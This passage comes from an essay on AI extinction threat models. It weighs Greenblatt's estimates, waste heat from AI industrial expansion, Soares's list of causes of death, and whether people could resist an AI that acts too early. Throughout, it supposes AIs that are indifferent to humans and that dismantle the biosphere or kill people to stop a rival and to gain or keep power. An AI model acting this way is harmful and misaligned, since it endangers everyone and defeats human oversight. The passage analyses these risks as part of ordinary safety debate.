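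People would have the best chance of resisting an AI that acts too soon. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter argued that before any AI was strong enough to wipe out humanity, a weaker one might well have tried and failed. That would give people a warning, and a reason to stop the next AI before it had built any industry.

### If heat could not kill anyone

Proof that waste heat could never kill people might hardly change Greenblatt's 25% estimate of the chance of extinction. He gives 15% to industrial expansion, and if heat were behind all of that, his estimate would fall to about 9%. But boiling the oceans is only one of his examples. The AIs might also take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, dismantle the Earth, or kill people who were slightly in the way. An AI that cared too little about people to stop overheating them would probably not avoid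 these either.

Most of the causes on Soares's list also depend on indifference. An AI that cared enough to keep people alive would protect them from hunger and cold as well as heat. The exception is killing people to prevent a rival, because Greenblatt doubts that a very small motive to keep people alive would stop an AI from doing so when it helped the AI gain or keep power.

People might die of something else first, which is a strong reason to doubt that heat would be the cause of extinction but does little to weaken the prediction of extinction itself. The more ways an indifferent AI has of killing everyone early, the less likely anyone is to survive long enough to die of heat. Successful resistance would undermine both predictions, because people who stopped the AI in time would escape the other causes of death as well.
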